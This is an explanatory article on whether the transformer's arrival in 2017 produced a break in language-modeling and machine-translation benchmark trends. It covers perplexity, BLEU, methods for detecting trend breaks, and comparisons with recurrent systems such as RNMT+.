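# How the transformer's arrival showed up in language-modeling and NLP benchmark trends, 2017 to 2019

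## Recurrent networks, transformers and the scores used to compare them

The transformer is a neural network architecture for text and other sequences. Eight researchers at Google, including Vaswani and Shazeer, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper mostly about machine translation. Within about two years it had replaced the recurrent network as the standard design in most research on language processing. Researchers tracked progress on a handful of public benchmarks, and several of those records run from well before 2017 to well after it, which makes it possible to examine how big the change was and whether it stands out from the progress already under way.

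Most of these benchmarks measure language modeling, the prediction of text from the text before it. A language model cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and at each position gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) uses the phrase "party on Tuesday" as an example. A decent model should give "Tuesday" a fair probability after "party on", even if the full phrase never occurs in its training text. The simple models common at the time counted short word sequences and ignored everything more than a few words back. Neural models instead learn by repeatedly adjusting their weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Recurrent networks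 and transformers share that objective but differ in how they compute the prediction from the earlier tokens.

### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

A recurrent network carries a vector, its hidden state, from one token to the next. At each step it combines the previous state with the new token, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$, and predicts the next token from the result. In the sentence "The letters in the drawer were old," the plural subject is four words before "were", so the network can use it to predict the verb only if the hidden state still holds that information.

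In the simplest recurrent networks that trace fades fast. The training signal has to travel back through every intervening step, and it tends to shrink on the way (the "vanishing gradient" problem), so the network hardly learns to keep anything for long. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and was the usual remedy. It adds a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$. In the version that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, used, the update is

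$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The network computes the three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ from the current input and the previous hidden state, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new content $g_t$ goes in, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. With a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0, the cell passes through a step almost unchanged, so "plural subject" can last for four words or forty. There are limits in practice. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, cite a measurement that LSTM language models make use of about 200 words of context on average.

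Recurrent networks are also slow, because they cannot compute $h_3$ before $h_2$, or $h_2$ before $h_1$. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the backward pass, which works out the weight updates, is sequential too. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. A recurrent network can use this parallelism by processing many texts together, but it must still work through each text in order, and memory limits how many long texts fit on the machine at once.

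### Attention, with and without recurrence

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. The first neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and another, the decoder, to write the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, since translation quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Their system kept the encoder's state at every source word. For each word of the translation, it computed a weighted average of those states, with weights that depended on the decoder's current state. A version trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no drop in quality on sentences of 50 words or more.

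Both halves of that system were still recurrent. Three years later, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that nearly all attention mechanisms were used together with a recurrent network. Some language models also combined the two. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gave an LSTM a form of attention over the previous 100 words, so that it could copy a rare name that had just appeared. The new step in 2017 was therefore to remove recurrence. This is especially relevant to the translation results, because the recurrent systems that the transformer beat already had attention.

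A transformer relies on self-attention, in which the positions of a text draw on one another. Each position produces three vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of a position's query with every key, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key,

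$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the sentence about the drawer, the position that predicts "were" can take information from "letters" in one step, however many words are between them. A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, since otherwise the network could copy the answer. The original transformer ran eight of these attention operations in parallel in each layer, followed them with a small feed-forward network at every position, and stacked six such layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. The attention formula does not depend on word order, so the network adds a code for each token's position to its input.

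The attention formula is a pair of matrix multiplications that cover every position at once, which graphics processors do well. Vaswani and colleagues compared recurrent and self-attention layers for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$. A recurrent layer needs a number of consecutive steps that grows with $n$, while self-attention needs a constant number. Total arithmetic grows as $n\cdot d^2$ for the recurrent layer and as $n^2\cdot d$ for self-attention. With vectors of length 512, the size in their base model, those terms imply that self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer on a 50-token sentence and about ten times as much on a 5,000-token document.

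The gain in parallelism applies to training, when the whole text is known in advance. A transformer still generates text one token at a time. Two earlier convolutional translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, also processed all positions in parallel during training, but the number of operations they needed to connect two words grew with the distance between them. Faster training lets a laboratory train a larger model, or train on more text, with the same machines and time. It does not by itself make a model more accurate, so some of the architecture's benefit may appear in the records as a benefit of scale.

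The 2017 transformer design had mixed success with long contexts at first. Self-attention makes distant words easy to reach, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text length. Early transformer language models therefore split their training text into segments (a few hundred characters each, in one prominent case) and passed no information between them. Dai and colleagues fixed this in January 2019 by storing the states from the previous segment and letting the next one attend to them. They estimated that their model learned dependencies 80% longer than recurrent networks did and 450% longer than ordinary transformers did. These estimates imply that ordinary transformers learned dependencies about a third as long as recurrent networks did.

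### Perplexity, bits per character and BLEU

The usual score for a word-level language model is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token on text held out from training:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the four words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/20, their product is 1/1,600, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,600, or about 6.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely words. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 words would have a perplexity of exactly 100.

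Log-perplexity is the logarithm of this number, and it equals the average loss, or cross-entropy. For the four words it is about 1.84 in natural-log units (nats), or 2.66 bits. Trends are easier to judge on this scale because equal percentage reductions in perplexity appear as equal drops. Falls in perplexity from 100 to 90 and from 30 to 20 are both ten points, but in log-perplexity the second is nearly four times as large. The choice of scale also affects how impressive a result looks. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) described a single improvement as a 35% reduction in perplexity or a 10% reduction in cross-entropy. Goodman suspected that researchers preferred perplexity because a 20% reduction sounds much better than one of 0.32 bits.

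Models that predict characters report bits per character, the average loss per character in base-2 units. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) estimated word perplexity on Penn Treebank as roughly 2 to the power of 5.6 times the bits per character, because words in that corpus average about 5.6 characters. There, 1.32 bits per character corresponded to a perplexity of 167 and 1.24 to about 124, so differences in the second decimal place are significant.

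Perplexities from different benchmarks are not comparable, partly because the vocabularies differ. Word-level corpora replace rare words with a single "unknown" token, and predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one. The perplexity of uniform random guessing also differs, because it equals the vocabulary size, which is 10,000 on Penn Treebank and 267,735 on WikiText-103.

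A subtler problem is that perplexity per token depends on the tokenizer. Two models can give a ten-word sentence the same probability, with a total loss of 40 nats, and still get different perplexities. If one predicts whole words, its loss is 4 nats per token and its perplexity is about 55. If the other splits the sentence into 13 pieces, its perplexity is about 22. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this artifact, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that the result is still not neutral. Untrained models that give every token the same probability ought to tie, yet their scores per byte differ depending on their tokenizers. These effects matter little within a benchmark where every model predicts the same units, but they make comparison difficult when a model uses its own tokenizer.

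Some scores in the tables come from dynamic evaluation, which updates a model's weights during the test instead of keeping them fixed as usual. The model predicts a short stretch of test text, is scored on it, and then trains on it before going on to the next. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, used stretches of five words or 20 characters. The procedure is legitimate because the model never trains on a word before predicting it. It helps because a name that has appeared once in a text will probably appear again. On WikiText-2, a small Wikipedia corpus, it lowered one LSTM's perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3. *Mind the Gap* (2021) showed that it also works on a transformer, Transformer-XL, so a fair comparison of architectures uses it for every model or for none.

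Translation has its own score, BLEU, which measures how much a system's output overlaps with a human reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The score is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the output is too short. A good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the reference. BLEU also has no fixed conversion to perplexity, so a two-point gain in BLEU can't be compared directly with a gain in log-perplexity.

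### The benchmarks

The transformer was first tested on WMT 2014, a benchmark from an annual machine translation workshop. The training set has about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and about 36 million for English–French. The test consists of news text, with 3,003 sentences for English–French.

In language modeling, "Penn Treebank" means a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from a larger corpus that Mitchell Marcus and colleagues described in 1993. Since about 2010, language modelers have used a simplified version in lower case, with no punctuation and with every number replaced by the letter N. It has 929,000 training words and 82,000 test words, and "unknown" replaces 4.8% of the tokens. This is tiny by later standards, and large networks soon memorize the training text. Scores therefore depend at least as much on how well researchers prevent memorization as on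 the network's design.

Merity and colleagues released WikiText-103 in September 2016 as a more realistic alternative. It contains about 103 million words from 28,475 Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", with capitals, punctuation and numbers left in. The articles are whole, so a model can benefit from using distant context.

The One Billion Word benchmark, which Chelba and colleagues published in December 2013, has about 0.8 billion words of news and a vocabulary of 793,471. Its sentences are in random order, so earlier sentences don't help a model predict the next one. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model learns from a large amount of data rather than how well it uses long context. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) criticized it in *No News is Good News* because its news, collected in 2011, is out of date. This puts models trained on newer text at a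 disadvantage, but it affects models trained on the benchmark's own training data much less.

Two character-level benchmarks come from Wikipedia. enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a March 2006 copy of the encyclopedia, originally used for the Hutter Prize, a data compression contest. It includes page markup and foreign scripts, and its "characters" are bytes, with 205 distinct values. text8 is a cleaned version with only the 26 letters and the space. Researchers usually reserve the last 5% of each for testing. Both benchmarks require a model to learn spelling and to follow an article's topic over thousands of characters.

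*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. A system's overall score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples. Wang and colleagues included the small ones to favor systems that bring in general knowledge of language from elsewhere. GLUE appeared in April 2018, ten months after the transformer, so there are no earlier GLUE scores to compare with the transformer's.

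The main way to bring in such knowledge is pretraining. Researchers first train a network on a large body of general text, typically to predict words, and then adapt it to the task or test it on the task directly. Pretraining does not require a transformer. Bahdanau and colleagues mentioned the possibility of pretraining their recurrent encoder in 2014, and the best baseline in the GLUE paper used ELMo, a pretrained LSTM. But the best-known pretrained models of 2018 and 2019 were transformers, and they were larger than their predecessors and trained on more text. A new record from those years may be partly due to the architecture, pretraining, size, data, or better tuning that an LSTM could also have had. Did the records break from their earlier trends after June 2017, and where they did, was the architecture the reason?

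## What would count as a break in a benchmark trend

A benchmark trend can break through a jump or a change of slope. In a jump, the score suddenly becomes much better than the old trend predicted, then keeps improving at the old rate. After a change of slope, the score improves at a faster rate from then on, so its distance from the old trend keeps growing, though there may be no sudden gain. For the transformer, a jump would suggest a one-off gain equal to some number of years of ordinary research. A lasting change of slope would suggest that the architecture made further gains easier, for instance by making larger models practical to train.

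A sudden jump and a faster rate of progress can arrive together. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives superconductors as an example. These materials lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The best ones in 1986 worked at around 30 kelvin. A compound from 1987 worked at over 90 kelvin, and related materials reached about 125 by 1988. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the study Grace was summarizing, counts the 1987 compound as a jump of 140 years, but progress also sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. Grace considers the new rate more important than the jump.

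Whether a trend shows a break also depends on which results it includes. A record series keeps only the best score at each date, so it follows the strongest team. The average of all published results follows the typical team, which may have a small model and no interest in records. One team can therefore change the slope of the record series while other teams improve at the same rate as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that this happened with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. The best score on the index began to climb about twice as fast around the middle of 2024. When the data were split by company, OpenAI's scores sped up at that point, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Conversely, a new architecture can improve most published results without beating a record reached through months of careful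 tuning.

### Measuring a jump in years of prior progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. In its example, a technology that improves by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the progress came 95 years early.

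For a language-modeling record, where lower is better, the same calculation is

$$\text{years of prior progress}=\frac{L_{\text{predicted}}-L_{\text{observed}}}{r}$$

Here $L_{\text{predicted}}$ is the log-perplexity the old trend predicts for the date of the new result, $L_{\text{observed}}$ is the log-perplexity the new model reached, and $r$ is the yearly fall in log-perplexity before that result. Suppose the record was 4.0 at the start of 2015 (a perplexity of 55) and had been falling by 0.1 a year. The trend predicts 3.7 for the start of 2018. If a new model reaches 3.4 (a perplexity of 30), the jump is 0.3 divided by 0.1, or three years.

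This number is very sensitive to $r$, which affects both the prediction and the division. If the true earlier rate was 0.05 a year, the trend predicts 3.85, and the same model is nine years ahead. If it was 0.2, the trend predicts 3.4 and there is no jump. A handful of noisy records from before 2017 may not be enough to tell those rates apart.

AI Impacts noted only jumps of more than ten years and called those of 100 years or more large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Just over half of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, but the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so that share is roughly an upper bound for technology in general.

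The ten-year threshold is probably too high for language modeling. In the example above, a ten-year jump would mean a perplexity almost two-thirds lower than the trend predicted. An invention can also change a field and still fail this test. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped turn that field to deep learning, did not reach ten years whether AI Impacts used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, though the earlier trend was only two years long. Robustness is more useful here than the threshold, because any series of records moves in steps, and a new step means little unless it is large compared with the earlier ones.

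### Fitting a line with a bend

Another method fits one equation to all the results at once:

$$L(t)=a-b\,t-c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)-d\,D(t)$$

The dummy variable $D(t)$ is 0 before the suspected break date $\tau$ and 1 from then on. Log-perplexity falls by $b$ a year before the break and by $b+c$ a year after it, and $d$ is the size of any jump. The model becomes a line that bends at $\tau$ if the $d$ term is left out, or two parallel lines, one lower than the other, if the $c$ term is left out. If $c$ and $d$ are both near zero, a single straight line describes the data and there was no break. Ho and colleagues later ran a test on pooled results with a 2017 cutoff.

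Adding terms to a trend line never makes the fit worse, so a better fit alone doesn't show a break. A commenter raised this under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post that compared a straight line with a two-segment one, pointing out that the extra parameter can always be used to hit the last point exactly. To count as a break, the fit must improve by more than chance would explain, and a short series can't show whether it does.

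It can also be hard to tell a jump from a bend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, charted capability scores for Anthropic's models and argued against a jump alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart several times, leaving out different models, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.

An analyst who picks the break date $\tau$ by looking at the data is more likely to find a false break. For the transformer, the analyst can instead set $\tau$ to June 2017, when the architecture was published. But that date may be too early for language modeling, because transformers could not carry information between segments of text until January 2019. A real effect could therefore appear well after June 2017, and an analyst who keeps moving $\tau$ to look for it is again more likely to find a false break.

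A change in trend may be real even if only a few data points support it. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, and it originally found that this length doubled every seven months. It noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on six data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, later models confirmed the faster trend.

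### OpenAI's loss data from 2026

OpenAI's recent log-perplexity results show how these choices work out in practice. The company tested 13 base models since GPT-3.5, meaning models after pretraining and before any further training, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and wanted AI developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

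METR's two-segment line bends in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A further drop of 0.05 would take more than two years at the earlier rate and less than four months at the later one. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, and its second segment covers only about nine months.

The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 is roughly as large as the entire fall that a slope of 0.022 implies between 2022 and February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, almost three years later. A fit that began with GPT-4 would therefore have a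 nearly flat first segment, and the ratio between the slopes would be much larger than seven. A series that tracked only record scores would show improvement a year before the bend, because GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's later range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. Its researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, so benchmark results can improve while the base model's loss hardly changes.

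Anthropic's chief science officer then released that company's loss curve. METR also saw a speed-up there in 2026, but it was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR warned against comparing the curves directly because the two companies used different test data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that the measure does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code. Similarly, a break in GLUE scores in 2017–2019 need not coincide with a break in perplexity.

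In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare computing power for several larger training runs. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for omitting it.

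By a rough calculation using METR's two slopes, log-perplexity fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026. Spread evenly over that period, the fall is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier slope. On gw's account, progress should also slow once the backlog is used up. If the fast rate instead continues for several years, the case for a real change of slope becomes much stronger. For the transformer, enough time has already passed to check whether it did.

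### Other ways to create or hide a break

Research that builds up unnoticed can also produce a jump without any sudden discovery. Grace's example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the record for passenger liners. Airplanes had been improving since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the record until one had the range to cross the ocean. Similarly, a new kind of language model doesn't appear in a series of record results until it beats the best old one.

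Whether a result counts as a break also depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the growth of warships in that period better. In language modeling, the usual choice is between perplexity and its logarithm. If the record perplexity falls by ten points a year from 100 to 50, the trend is a straight line in raw perplexity. In log-perplexity, the yearly fall grows from 0.11 to 0.18, and a line with two segments would fit better than a single straight line.

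Floor effects work in the other direction, and can make a good idea look minor if it arrives late in a benchmark's life. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain loss. If that floor is 3.0 on some benchmark, a new method that removes a fifth of the avoidable loss lowers a record of 4.0 by 0.2, but a record of 3.2 by only 0.04.

Even a clear break doesn't identify its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four measures of recent AI progress. Three sped up, while a single straight line best fit the fourth, an index based on coding tests that allow five attempts and no outside tools. But within the same few months, developers were using more reinforcement learning, and models were spending more computation on each answer and had begun to write out their reasoning, so the timing of the acceleration can't show which change caused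 it. The transformer's effect is hard to isolate for the same reason, because pretraining and much larger models followed so closely behind it.

Training data is easy to overlook as a cause of a break in a trend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The period they studied begins after the transformer's arrival, so the results don't measure its effect, but they suggest caution about any record set by a model trained on more or better text than its predecessors.

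One way to check whether model size explains a break is to plot the trend against training computation instead of date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart drawn this way. A bend should disappear on such a chart if it came only from larger training runs, but remain if it came from better methods.

Finally, the test itself can change. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the held-out dataset is small. Dynamic evaluation is a clearer example from the older benchmarks. It lowered one LSTM's log-perplexity on WikiText-2 by 0.40 without changing the architecture. At a prior rate of 0.1 a year, that would count as four years of progress.

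## Translation scores on WMT 2014

WMT 2014 records were already rising quickly when the transformer appeared. The leading recurrent system was Google's GNMT, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* in September 2016. It had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, joined by attention, and it split rare words into pieces. In January 2017, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* presented a version of GNMT with fewer LSTM layers and a "mixture of experts", up to 2,048 small networks of which only a few process any given word. This version had about 30 times as many parameters as GNMT but needed less than half the arithmetic per word. In May 2017, Gehring, Auli and colleagues introduced ConvS2S, a system without recurrence, in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. It builds up its representation of each word from the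 neighboring words, layer by layer.

The table below lists BLEU scores for translation from English, taken from each system's own paper. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training compute, which is given in units of $10^{18}$ floating-point operations. Each ensemble averages the predictions of eight separately trained models, which usually raises the score but takes eight times the compute. GNMT's scores include a final stage of reinforcement learning that trains the model to raise BLEU directly.

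| Date | System | Type | German BLEU | French BLEU | German cost | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2016 | GNMT | single | 24.60 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| Jan 2017 | Mixture-of-experts LSTM | single | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S | single | 25.16 | 40.51 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Jun 2017 | Transformer (base) | single | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Jun 2017 | Transformer (big) | single | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |
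| Sep 2016 | GNMT | ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S | ensemble | 26.43 | 41.44 | 77 | 1,200 |

In German, the big transformer beat the best single model by 2.4 BLEU and the best ensemble by 2.0. Even the base model beat both ensembles. In French, the big transformer beat the best single model by only 1.2 BLEU, the eight-model ConvS2S ensemble by 0.4, and a ten-model version, which scored 41.62, by 0.2. The base model's French score was lower than that of every other system in the table.

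The French score is also uncertain. In *Attention Is All You Need*, it is 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text, and the lower figure would put the transformer behind both ensembles. A second German score, 27.5 for a model with 165 million parameters, appears in the abstract in the conference proceedings. It would still be more than 1 BLEU above the best earlier ensemble.

### The cost of training

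Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation used in training by multiplying training time, the number of processors and an assumed speed for each processor. The big transformer, for example, trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). This method measures machine time, so if a recurrent network leaves its processors idle, the estimate counts the idle time as arithmetic. That is reasonable for estimating what a laboratory has to pay, but it overstates how much calculation the older designs needed.

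By these estimates, the big transformer for German took about as much computation to train as a single GNMT or mixture-of-experts model, and it translated considerably better. The French version did only slightly better than the ensembles but took about a fiftieth of the computation.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared costs at a fixed level of quality. Their starting point was the system from Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which scored 34.8 on English–French. They put its training cost at $4.0\times10^{19}$ operations. The base transformer's full run took $3.3\times10^{18}$, and it reached the older system's level about 20% of the way through:

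$$\frac{4.0\times10^{19}}{0.20\times3.3\times10^{18}}\approx 61$$

The transformer needed about 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier. At that rate, efficiency doubled every six months, compared with every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's main study of image recognition.

Much of this gain predates the transformer. The 2014 system had no attention, and it lost points on words outside its vocabulary. By late 2016, GNMT had attention, word pieces and residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train. GNMT scored about 1 BLEU higher on French with word pieces than with whole words.

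A comparison with GNMT is therefore more informative about the transformer, and Hernandez and Brown found a factor of nine in that comparison. If the gains multiply, the earlier advances account for the remaining factor of about seven. This split is rough because the two comparisons use different quality levels.

Both factors probably overstate the transformer's advantage somewhat, because the calculation counts the older system's entire training run but only the part of the transformer's run before it caught up. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this problem in their image-recognition study, where the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if the original researchers had stopped training once their model had nearly converged.

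### A recurrent model with the transformer's training methods

Many of the training techniques that came with the transformer also work on recurrent networks. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of these techniques from that of the architecture. They built a recurrent system called RNMT+ and compared it with the transformer and ConvS2S, using the same software framework, data preparation and scoring method for all three.

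RNMT+ started from GNMT's design. Its encoder had six LSTM layers that each read the sentence in both directions, and its decoder had eight ordinary LSTM layers. Chen and colleagues then added four main techniques:

- multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side, as the transformer does
- layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to keep training stable
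- label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct word
- synchronous training, in which all processors contribute to each update together, with a learning rate that starts low and rises

The GPU-hours in this table are the reported training time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German GPU-hours | French GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
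| GNMT (score from its own paper) | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 640 | 14,016 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.26 | 39.43 | 272 | 1,440 |
| Transformer (big) | 27.94 | 40.73 | 768 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 1,280 | 3,840 |

RNMT+ beat the big transformer by 0.55 BLEU in German and 0.27 in French. The French result is best treated as a tie, because Chen and colleagues report how much each score fluctuated near the end of training but not how much it would vary between training runs. Two of the transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, co-wrote the paper, so an unfairly weak transformer probably doesn't explain RNMT+'s higher scores.

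The transformer scores here are lower than the original ones mainly because of stricter reporting. Chen and colleagues didn't average the weights from several points in training, which Vaswani and colleagues had done, and they avoided post-processing steps that add about 0.6 BLEU. The base model is an exception. Its French score was 1.3 BLEU higher than the original 38.1, probably because it trained for 1,440 GPU-hours instead of about 100.

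RNMT+ needed 1.7 times as many GPU-hours to train as the big transformer for German and twice as many for French, even though the two models had almost the same number of parameters and RNMT+ did slightly less arithmetic per sentence. It took more GPU time because it had to read text in order. Chen and colleagues trained RNMT+ on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16, so both finished in about the same number of days.

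They also removed the techniques one at a time on English–French. RNMT+ lost 1.3 BLEU without synchronous training, 0.7 without label smoothing, and 0.6 with single-head attention. Without layer normalization, neither RNMT+ nor the transformer would train stably. The full RNMT+ was 2.05 BLEU ahead of GNMT, so better training and better attention could plausibly account for most of the gap between GNMT and the big transformer on English–French.

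The experiment shows that once researchers knew the transformer's techniques, they could get the same translation quality with recurrence as without it, provided they had more GPUs. RNMT+ uses multi-head attention, which came from the transformer paper, and the transformer also inspired the way it uses layer normalization. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recurrent translation would have reached these scores by April 2018 if nobody had invented the transformer.

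Chen and colleagues also paired each system's encoder with the other's decoder. A transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12 in French, about the same as RNMT+ itself, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. They concluded that self-attention is better for reading the source sentence and recurrence is better for writing the translation. Since a translation decoder is a kind of language model, this result did not clearly suggest that transformers would take over language modeling. The best hybrids used both kinds of layer in the encoder and a recurrent decoder, and scored 28.84 in German and 41.67 in French.

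Recurrent systems remained competitive for some time after that. *DTMT* (December 2018) describes a deeper recurrent design that outperformed both RNMT+ and the 2017 transformer on both language pairs. By then, however, transformers had improved on their 2017 scores.

### Why BLEU scores are hard to compare

Most of the comparisons above use scores that different teams computed in different ways. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed how much these differences can change a score. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, so the score depends on how the text is split into words. If the scoring program splits "rich-text" at the hyphen, a correct translation gets several matches instead of one.

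Post scored the same translations from one 2017 system with several common settings, and the English–German score ranged from 25.8 to 26.6. German–English had the largest range of any language pair, at 1.8 points. Ignoring capitalization added about another half point in English–German, and Post could not tell from the GNMT and transformer papers whether their scores were case-insensitive.

The English–German test set exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, because the organizers removed about a tenth of the data during the original evaluation and later restored it. Many researchers do not specify which version they used.

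GNMT's scores are an example of this confusion. Wu and colleagues' paper gives 24.17, 24.61 and 24.67 in different places for its German single model without reinforcement learning, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* lists the same system at 24.91. Post released a scoring tool called SacreBLEU to standardize the settings, but *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers in 2020 were still comparing copied scores and did not always use the tool.

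*Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reports WMT 2014 scores for the same transformer translations under two scoring methods. The German score was 29.3 by the usual method and 28.6 with SacreBLEU, and the French scores were 43.2 and 41.4. The French difference of 1.8 is more than four times the original transformer's lead over the eight-model ConvS2S ensemble.

A small gain in BLEU also does not necessarily mean better translations. Reinforcement learning raised the English-to-French score of GNMT's ensemble by 0.8 points, but human judges rated the translations 4.46 out of 6 before and 4.44 after. The judges saw only 500 examples, so they could have missed a small improvement. Still, the transformer's lead over the English-to-French ensembles was smaller than 0.8 points.

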